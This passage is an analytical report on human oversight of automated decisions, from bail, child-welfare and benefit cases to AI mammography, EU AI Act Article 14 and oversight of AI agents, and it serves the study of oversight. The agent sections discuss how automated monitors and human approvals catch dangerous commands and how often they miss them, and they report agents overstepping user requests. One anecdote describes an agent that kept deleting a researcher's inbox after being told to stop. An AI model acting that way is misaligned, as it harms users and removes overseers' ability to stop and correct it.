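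Incentives affect judges too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct hardly changed. In Kentucky, Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges who follow the algorithm get less of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Interviews in four large US criminal courts, reported in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), suggest that judges also cite scores selectively to justify harsh conditions. So judges who agree with a score may be using it to protect themselves,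 without being persuaded by it.

### Child-welfare call screeners

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from public records about the family. If the score for the risk that a child will enter foster care is 18 or more, the system labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff investigated only 66% of these cases.

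A software fault let researchers test whether staff could tell correct scores from wrong ones. For a time, the system miscalculated some of the model's inputs, often returning zeros, and so displayed wrong scores. The researchers later calculated the correct scores. Staff investigated 57% of the cases that the system had wrongly labelled mandatory, which is lower than 66% but still more than half.

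They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited.

A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the model should have produced. It does not mean the family was safe, and a family with a low score may still need a visit because of what the caller said. Staff could hear about the current allegation and look up the original records, which held the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired since then, who have always had a score, would do as well.

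The staff's overrides also narrowed the racial gap in investigations. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, calculated that 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children would have been investigated under the algorithm alone. Staff using it investigated 50.2% and 43.1%. Black children were therefore 16% more likely than white children to be investigated, compared with 36% under the algorithm alone.

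It is unclear whether the staff were also more accurate. In the researchers' first analysis, staff were right for 46.5% of children, and the algorithm alone would have been right for 51.0%. After the county sent corrected data, the figures were 50.4% for staff and 48.4% for the algorithm. The measure is also unreliable because it checks predictions against later events, such as a child's removal from home, that an investigation can bring about.

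Randomised trials elsewhere show more clearly whether scores help staff. In a Colorado county, teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which families to visit. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave the teams access to risk scores for a randomly chosen subset of 4,681 children. Using the scores was voluntary, and the teams recorded them in at least 73% of the decisions where they had one. Children whose scores were available to the teams had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. The effect on a broader index of harm was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

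The Colorado score summarised a family's history but ignored the new allegation, which the teams had just heard. Their meeting notes suggest that the score spared them from piecing together the history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. Their estimate relies on modelling because the law did not allow a comparison group in which the algorithm made the decisions.

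*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial in Northampton County with 4,752 referrals. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The trial found no evidence that racial gaps widened. Both trials compared staff who had a score with staff who didn't, so they are good evidence that an algorithm can help people decide, but weaker evidence that people improve on the algorithm.

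### Job centres in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted every unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A counsellor interviewed the person at a computer and chose from preset answers, each worth 0 to 8 points, according to GISWatch. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. The first profile received 2% of people, the second 65%, and the third, which offered the least help, 33% (Niklas, *Profiling the unemployed*). The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire from interviewees, in case they tailored their answers (*Changing social citizenship through information technology*).

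Counsellors could override the algorithm but were reluctant to, even when they disliked it. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) traces this to the policy and to how the offices worked, including ambiguous rules, electronic surveillance and working conditions. Openly overriding the algorithm also makes the counsellor personally responsible for the result, which is the kind of blame Green warned about.

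Some counsellors worked around the algorithm instead of openly correcting it. A counsellor who thought someone deserved more help could pick a different preset answer so that the algorithm assigned a profile that provided it. The file would then show that the counsellor had agreed with the algorithm.

Despite their reluctance, the counsellors were dissatisfied with the system. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The country's Human Rights Commissioner referred it to the Constitutional Court, arguing mainly that parliament should have decided which data the system could use. The government then decided to scrap it.

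### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's Robodebt scheme took officials out of decisions about benefit debts. To recover overpaid benefits, the Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Its software divided the annual figure by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result was higher than the reported income, as ACS, the Australian Computer Society, explains. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, but its decisions were as automated as an AI system's.

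Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Their income averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the software would count A$1,000 as unreported income in every fortnight they were on benefits.

An official who asked for payslips would have caught this mistake, but one who only checked the calculation would have approved the debt, because the division was correct even though the method was wrong. About 526,000 people received debt notices, according to ACS. The Royal Commission into the scheme found it "neither fair nor legal" (Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It also called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

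Proper checks would have been expensive. By the end of 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. If each check took half an hour, checking them all would have required about 270 full-time officials.

The scheme lacked effective oversight from senior people as well as checks on individual cases. The public was criticising it heavily by the end of 2016, but the government persisted until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income (APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024)). For almost three years, senior people knew about the complaints and had the power to halt the system, so putting a human in command gives little protection if that person does not want to stop.

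### Swedish breast screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan, and the second can see the first one's assessment. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which AI helped decide how many radiologists would read each scan.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how radiologists read scans with AI support. The AI scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more, but radiologists looked at the unmarked images first. A radiologist always made the final decision on whether to recall the woman for more tests.

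The table gives the results by score for the AI group among the first 80,000 women.

| AI risk score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under the standard procedure. In both groups, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. They did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

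The researchers also followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did.

The Swedish procedure differs from a law that simply adds a reviewer, such as one requiring a second radiologist to read every scan. An earlier meta-analysis cited by Lång and colleagues found that adding a second radiologist detects about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. At 50 scans an hour, this is about 45 hours of extra reading for each extra cancer. The AI procedure found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than double reading, with less work, because it moved the second radiologist to the scans where cancer was most likely.

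The Swedish researchers also measured what radiologists working with the AI missed, and compared the results with radiologists' previous practice. An office that adds a reviewer to satisfy a law usually has no comparison group or equivalent of the two-year follow-up, so it doesn't learn whether the reviewer helped.

The trial can't show whether radiologists improved on the AI, since no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. About two-thirds of the radiologists' readings in the AI group were of scans with scores of 1 to 7, and they found six cancers in those scans. That is about 100 hours of reading per cancer. People will disagree about whether this is a good use of radiologists' time, but the trial provides figures for that debate.

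All the reading took place at one centre, with one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists. Lång and colleagues warn that the benefits could also shrink if radiologists come to rely on the AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. This single study was not randomised, so other changes might explain the fall.

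### What an override rate means

The bail judges who outperformed the algorithm overrode it about as often as those who did worse, so a supervisor could not have told them apart from override rates alone. An override rate depends on how often the system is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches and how many correct outputs the reviewer overrides. Different combinations can produce the same rate, as in these invented examples of 1,000 outputs each.

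| Reviewer and system | Wrong outputs | Overrides | Overrides that were right | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, good system | 20 | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Inattentive reviewer, poor system | 100 | 20 | 15 | 90 |
| Vigilant reviewer, poor system | 200 | 180 | 160 | 60 |
| Prejudiced reviewer, good system | 20 | 180 | 4 | 192 |

Researchers in the Swedish trial told radiologists to recall women whose scans the AI placed in the top 1% for risk, except for obvious false alarms. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI flagged 490 in this way. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, and 136 of those had cancer. The 61% override rate is not necessarily a sign of disdain for the AI, because recalling all 490 would have increased total recalls in the AI group by about a third. Whether the radiologists were right not to recall the other 301 depends on how many of those women later developed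 cancer.

It follows from the break-even condition that rechecking a sample of overrides can tell the vigilant reviewer apart from the prejudiced one. In the table, 89% of the vigilant reviewer's overrides were right, compared with 2% of the prejudiced reviewer's.

Rechecking overrides does not expose the inattentive reviewer, because 75% of that reviewer's overrides were right, almost as many as the careful reviewer's 80%. Rechecking accepted files would show the difference. A sample of 100 files accepted by the inattentive reviewer would contain about nine errors, while the same sample from the careful reviewer would probably contain none. Logs of how long reviewers spent and which documents they opened can suggest where to look, but a reviewer can open every document and still miss the error.

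Breaking down overrides by group may also reveal prejudice. In an earlier Kentucky study by Albright, which De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention. In Allegheny County, overrides narrowed the racial gap. Neither pattern alone shows whether reviewers are prejudiced, since an algorithm can be biased too and a reviewer may be correcting it. Comparing what later happened to people in each group who had similar scores helps to answer that question.

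Rechecking works for a misread payslip, where a second person can find the right answer, but less well for predictions, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date, because the second person is also guessing. To check predictions, an organisation needs to know the outcomes, and its own decisions hide some of them. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. If it assigned applications to recruiters at random, as the court's rota in effect did with defendants, the performance of people hired by its most lenient recruiters would give it some idea of how well the applicants rejected by stricter ones would have done.

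## Can people oversee AI agents that act faster than they can check?

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or an email account. People oversee agents poorly when they approve every step. They may do better if they set firm limits beforehand and focus on the few steps that are hard to undo, but researchers have tested this approach much less.

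Suppose the supermarket chain replaces its CV-scoring tool with an agent that reads applications, ranks the applicants, books interviews and emails rejections. The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The chain's agent would be high-risk, like the tool it replaces, so Article 14 would cover it too.

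### Why approving each step breaks down

If an AI agent asks a recruiter for 120 approvals a day and the recruiter gives each one ten seconds, reviewing a day of the agent's work takes 20 minutes. Ten seconds is long enough to read "Send rejection to this applicant?" but not to open the CV. At two minutes per request, the approvals would take four hours. Even ten-second approvals are disruptive, because a request arrives every four minutes on average over an eight-hour day.

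Some users switch approvals off to avoid the interruptions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what would happen. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

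Other harms become visible only across several requests. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week the refusals fall mainly on students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader, who cares about mentoring, would never have chosen that. The recruitment agent might likewise turn away people with career breaks, even though each email is defensible on its own. Spending longer on each email would not reveal the pattern, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out.

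### How often users say yes

The best figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, an AI agent for programmers. According to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the 97% does not prove that users are careless or that they trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver.

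An experiment commissioned by Anthropic provides clearer evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Anthropic ran the same commands past an automated check, a model that reviews each action and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's published counts imply the following results.

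| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%, since the testers stopped just six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the recruiter's day, 70 of the 120 requests would come after the fiftieth.

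Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in how they turned out. The testers were also not protecting their own work. The main gap is that Anthropic gives a hit rate for the check but no false-override rate. It reports that the check blocked something in about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, but not how many of those blocks were correct.

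People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve each action separately blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped. But they faced only 18 requests, all in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal. Overseers would have far less reason to stay alert if an agent overstepped only once in a thousand requests.

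Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for newer users. They had moved from approving actions beforehand (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop).

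Anthropic concludes that laws should not require people to approve every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene. The experiment with the testers supports the first point. The interruptions support the second less strongly, because many had little to do with catching errors. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Evidence from programming may also not apply to decisions such as rejecting a job applicant, which a recruiter cannot test in advance the way programmers test code before releasing it.

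### Setting limits beforehand

Article 14 requires prior approval only for biometric matches, so other systems can use different forms of oversight. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a reviewer meets the article's literal requirements but defeats its purpose. That design may not meet the literal requirements either, since the article requires oversight to be effective.

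One alternative is the anticipatory oversight that Baum and Laux described, in which people set limits before the system runs. In Baum and colleagues' version for agents, the person in charge writes down the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a case to a human. Afterwards, they inspect what the agent did and revise the document. The recruiter might let the agent book interviews but not reject anyone, tell it to ignore career breaks, and require it to stop if it cannot read a CV.

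Article 14 requires that overseers be able to monitor the agent, and limits written in advance give them something to check it against. But written limits alone don't let anyone stop a running agent, so the design also needs the handover conditions and a working stop control. Baum and colleagues treat limits as an addition to live intervention. They also warn that the documents could become a ritual that creates an illusion of control.

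It is less clear how the Act divides responsibility between the employer and the provider. Since the employer would write the agent's limits, that duty probably belongs with the employer's other duties under Article 26. The provider must build an agent that can follow the limits. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing such limits could count as a substantial modification, which would make the employer a provider.

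Yan's experiment tested a simple version of advance limits. Some participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The share of the assistant's overreach that they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than for people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32).

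The rules themselves caused little of the harm. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to the moment of action, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40% among people without rules. Yan did not establish why. Writing a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, and they felt no less in control than the others. Yan also recruited some participants only for the rules group, so the comparison was not fully random. Limits save attention only if they settle the decision in advance, as the 16 "never" rules did when they blocked 31 overreaching actions.

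### Approving only what cannot be undone

A recruiter could instead approve only irreversible steps. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) read Article 14 as allowing this. In their view, the provider's risk assessment determines whether a person must step in before, during or after an action. Later review alone is not enough if an irreversible action, such as a payment or an email to an outsider, would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

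Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of almost a million actions by agents built on its models were irreversible. At that rate, if the recruiter had to approve only irreversible actions, about one of the 120 requests would need approval, and the recruiter could spend the whole 20 minutes on it. But Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, and nearly half came from software engineering, where people can undo most mistakes. A recruitment agent that emails 40 rejections a day takes 40 irreversible actions, which leaves the recruiter 30 seconds to check each one.

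The agent could hold the rejections until the afternoon and present them together. The recruiter might then notice that a third of them were for people with career breaks. Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the work that depends on the held action, so the agent could keep booking interviews in the meantime.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major commercial platforms can already pause an agent before a consequential action and resume only after a person's decision is recorded. Amazon's version either asks for a simple confirmation or hands control back to the person, who can change the details first. This matches Article 14's requirement that people be able to override an output. Pausing before consequential actions does not cover steps that are harmless one by one, like the declined meetings, so the overall pattern also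 needs some review.

### Automated monitors that alert a person

An automated monitor can keep up with an agent, but Article 14 requires oversight by people. Software that silently blocks risky steps may reduce harm considerably without any person overseeing the agent. A monitor comes closer to meeting the article if it alerts someone who can understand the problem and stop the agent. Claude Code's automated check partly does this, because it returns to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

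The number of alerts then becomes the problem. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a monitor that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and calculates that the second can be less safe because the reviewer tires and starts approving everything. This result comes from a model rather than a study of people, but it fits the testers' decline from 17% to 5%. A monitor that sends few alerts can also miss dangerous actions, which the person then never hears about. Anthropic's check allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

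### What a log must contain

Checking records afterwards cannot take back a rejection email, and Article 14 covers oversight while the system is in use. Later review alone therefore cannot satisfy the article where the harm is serious and permanent. It does help people find patterns and improve the limits, and it may be the only way to establish whether oversight was possible.

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that an ordinary log is not enough to show whether a person could have intervened. Suppose a job applicant complains, and the log records that the agent sent the rejection email at 14:02:07 and had permission to do so. The record must also identify who had the authority to stop the email at that moment and how long they had to do so. If the recruiter got an alert two seconds before the email went out, they had no real chance to act. If the agent held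 the email for an hour, the recruiter had a chance, whether or not they used it.

Janssen claims only that this information is necessary. A log could include it and still be false or name someone incompetent. Janssen has planned an experiment in which panels of experts try to answer such questions from more and less detailed records, but has not reported results. Nannini and colleagues would also record the alert, the person's decision and the reasons for it, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective in practice as well as in design.

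Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour shifts over time, for instance as they build up memory or find new ways to combine their tools, cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements. If a provider cannot trace such changes, it cannot tell whether the agent is still the system it assessed. Baum and colleagues argue that if effective oversight needs limits that the agent reliably follows, and current technology cannot provide them, organisations should postpone high-risk uses. These are researchers' readings of the law, and by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents.

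### Accepting a stop

The safe stop that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires is harder to provide for an agent than for a scoring tool, because the agent may be halfway through a task. If a recruiter stops an agent while it is scheduling interviews, ten applicants may have invitations to interviews that are not on any manager's calendar. A safe stop would have to finish or cancel those bookings.

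Developers have begun writing rules for how their models should respond to human control. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), the new version is founded on faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight.

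Either company can change its own rules, and its model may not follow them. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to. Nannini and colleagues therefore want oversight to rest on constraints outside the model as well as on instructions to it. For example, the recruitment agent could have a stop button that cuts off its access to the email account, whatever the model does next.

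## What makes oversight effective, and how can it be tested?

Effective overseers can change the outcome, know enough to judge it, are able to pay attention and act, and want to prevent harm. An inspector can check the working arrangements that support these qualities, but needs to test the overseers on cases with known errors to find out whether they catch mistakes.

### The four conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls these conditions causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The paper assumes that the main aim of oversight is to reduce risk.

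An overseer has causal power if they can make a real difference to the system or its effects. They have epistemic access if they know enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. They have self-control if they can choose any available action and carry it out, which may be impossible if they are exhausted or the job is too dull for anyone to concentrate on. They have fitting intentions if they want to reduce risks while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

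By their definition, someone with the first three is morally responsible for the result. An organisation that denies its reviewers time or authority therefore cannot fairly blame them for missing errors.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has adopted the four conditions, and its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives examples of what happens without them. When the English exams regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence. The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was watching a television show. Staff handling Australia's Robodebt notices had targets that rewarded the number of notices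 over their accuracy.

Losing one condition for effective oversight can weaken another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash.

Sterz and colleagues leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague on purpose, because someone overseeing a factory robot needs different powers from someone overseeing university admissions. But this makes the definition hard to apply in an inspection. A benefit official's knowledge is sufficient only if they can use it to spot the software's errors, and an inspector can't tell that from a training certificate. The table lists things an inspector could check in a benefit office. Several of the checks come from Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which pairs conditions for human review in software security with indicators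 of whether an organisation meets them.

| Condition | What an inspector can observe |
|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | An official overrides a test file, and the inspector checks whether the letter changes. In a drill, the inspector times how long it takes to halt the software. |
| Access to information | The inspector opens past files to see whether the payslips and other evidence were available to the official at the time. |
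| Capacity to act well | The inspector compares the typical time per file with the time a careful review takes, and looks at the length of the queue. |
| Fitting motives | The inspector reads the targets and bonus rules, and finds out what happened to officials who often overrode the software. |

An official's motives are the hardest to inspect, because an inspector can see only what the office rewards or punishes. Even with good incentives, an official may be prejudiced or have conflicting duties. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must invite the best candidates to interview while also correcting the hiring tool's unfairness.

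### Arranging the work

An official who decides a case before seeing the software's recommendation cannot be swayed by it while deciding. In one-off decisions, designs that make people pause or commit to an answer first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, according to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026). But three such designs failed in a study of 373 people making decisions about violence risk in psychiatry, particularly among participants less inclined towards effortful thinking.

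People can also abandon their first judgement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 people had first given a different answer from the AI's. Those with the lowest confidence in their answer switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those with the highest. Switching is sensible when the AI is right, so this does not prove bias, but it suggests that recording a first judgement offers little protection when the official is guessing. Deciding every file from scratch would also use up the time the software was supposed to save, so an office might require it for only one file in ten.

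Offices can base a workload cap on the time a careful review takes. If a review takes 12 minutes and an official reviews files for six hours a day, the cap is 30 files a day. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during oversight work. Extra files need to wait or go to someone else, because the cap is useless if the software's recommendation takes effect on them without review.

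The best evidence on workload and rotation comes from airports, where staff search X-ray images of bags for weapons. EU law limits them to 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) tested that limit. In a laboratory, screeners who worked for an hour without a break performed as well as those who took ten minutes off after every 20. In a four-month study at a European airport, the share of threats detected fell over a session only when screeners had to examine many images per minute.

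Buser concludes that airports could consider screening sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. For the benefit office, the result suggests that limiting the pace of work matters more than rotating staff frequently. It may not apply to an analyst watching a dashboard where almost nothing happens, because the screeners always had another bag to examine. The EDPS also recommends rotating staff so they do not get too used to a task, but this evidence neither supports nor rules out that benefit.

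Officials need to be able to override the software without suffering for it. In Poland's job centres, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, according to the EDPS. The EDPS recommends in its checklist that organisations provide a formal way to stop the whole system without risk of reprisal, and that they record and analyse every override. Recording could discourage overrides if it means extra paperwork, and Sterz and colleagues warn that people may accept an output they doubt if they have to file a report after rejecting it. An office could reduce this problem by asking for the same short explanation for every override and for a random sample of approvals. The evidence on this consists of cases and plausible reasoning, but a trial that varied the paperwork would be fairly easy to run.

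### A second reviewer, and choosing the cases

Two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors would both miss only 9% if their mistakes were unrelated, as in the example of biometric matches. But two officials who check the same file tend to find the same errors hard to spot. Suppose half of all errors are hard, and each official misses 50% of those and 10% of the easy ones, such as a misread payslip. Each still misses 30% overall, but both miss 25% of the hard errors and 1% of the easy ones, or 13% of all errors.

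The four-point difference is the covariance, which measures how far the two officials' miss rates rise and fall together. Ghanem applies the same mathematics to AI systems that check each other's work, and cites an experiment in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

Choosing a second official with different expertise helps more. If the second official were a housing specialist who missed only 10% of the hard errors but 50% of the easy ones, the pair would miss 5% of each kind. So the second official should have different expertise from the first and be unable to see the first one's decision. The EDPS recommends separate checks for decisions with legal effects, and a documented process for settling disagreements.

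Offices can save time by having software choose which files officials review, but officials cannot correct an error in a file they never see. If the software selects only half of the files with errors and officials catch 65% of the errors in those files, the office catches 32.5% of all errors.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates two ways of checking US food benefit cases: reviewing only those an AI flags, or combining this with ordinary review. When the AI detected fewer errors than the study's main assumption, 17 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors by reviewing only flagged cases, compared with 25 that used both. Even when the AI caught every error of the kinds it could detect, the numbers were 21 and 27, because ordinary review also finds kinds of error that the AI cannot detect. Although these results are simulated, the reasoning applies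 to any filter that selects cases for review, so an office that uses one should also have officials review a random sample of the remaining files.

### Existing, operating and working

An inspector can ask for evidence that an oversight measure exists, that it is being used, or that it works. Auditors have long distinguished between a control's design, implementation and operating effectiveness, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site.

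The benefit office's policy that an official must review every refusal shows only that the measure exists on paper. Logs showing that officials opened the payslips and spent about 12 minutes on each refusal are evidence that the reviews take place. The inspector also needs cases in which the right answer is known, because neither the policy nor the logs show how many wrong refusals the officials caught.

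In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum compare checklists with empirical trials. A checklist based on Article 14 of the AI Act might ask whether the overseer has been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap, and a small company can complete one without hiring a psychologist. But an office could meet every item on the checklist even if its officials missed almost every error.

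In a trial, overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Trials can also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining the same output. They require expertise and money, and their results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat a trial when the software or staff change. Some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against, because definitions of fairness conflict.

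Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists and trials, for instance by running a trial when a checklist gives no clear result. However, a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, as in the office that ticks every box. It would be safer to decide whether to run a trial based on the harm an undetected error could do. Employers may also have trouble finding the tools for either approach. In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 industry professionals, of whom 11 mentioned a lack of AI-specific standards and eight a lack of assessment tools.

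### Planting errors

Airports have tested people with planted errors for many years. Their X-ray systems add images of guns, knives or bombs to the pictures of some real bags, typically 1% to 4%, and record whether the screener notices. The *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in its January 2020 version, prohibits warning the screener and requires a message afterwards with the result. The system must be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months.

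In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years. They found that it took about 100 images per person to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in people's scores reflects real differences between them. If a score has consequences for the person, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9. By the formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images per person, and reaching 0.9 about 390.

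They also compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who did better on planted images were more likely to catch the real items. Planted errors can predict performance on real ones, at least at this airport, even though an earlier study found that about a third of such images looked unrealistic.

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a similar test for AI advice. The investigators first choose mistakes that are serious but not obvious. They might insert these by editing the outputs by hand, or by instructing a language model to argue convincingly for a wrong answer. Next, they assess the risk. A drill during normal work is more realistic, but someone might act on the false advice, so some drills belong in a test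 environment. Hunter and colleagues rule out drills in live nuclear command. Afterwards, the investigators repair any harm and debrief the staff, who might otherwise become anxious or start rejecting good advice.

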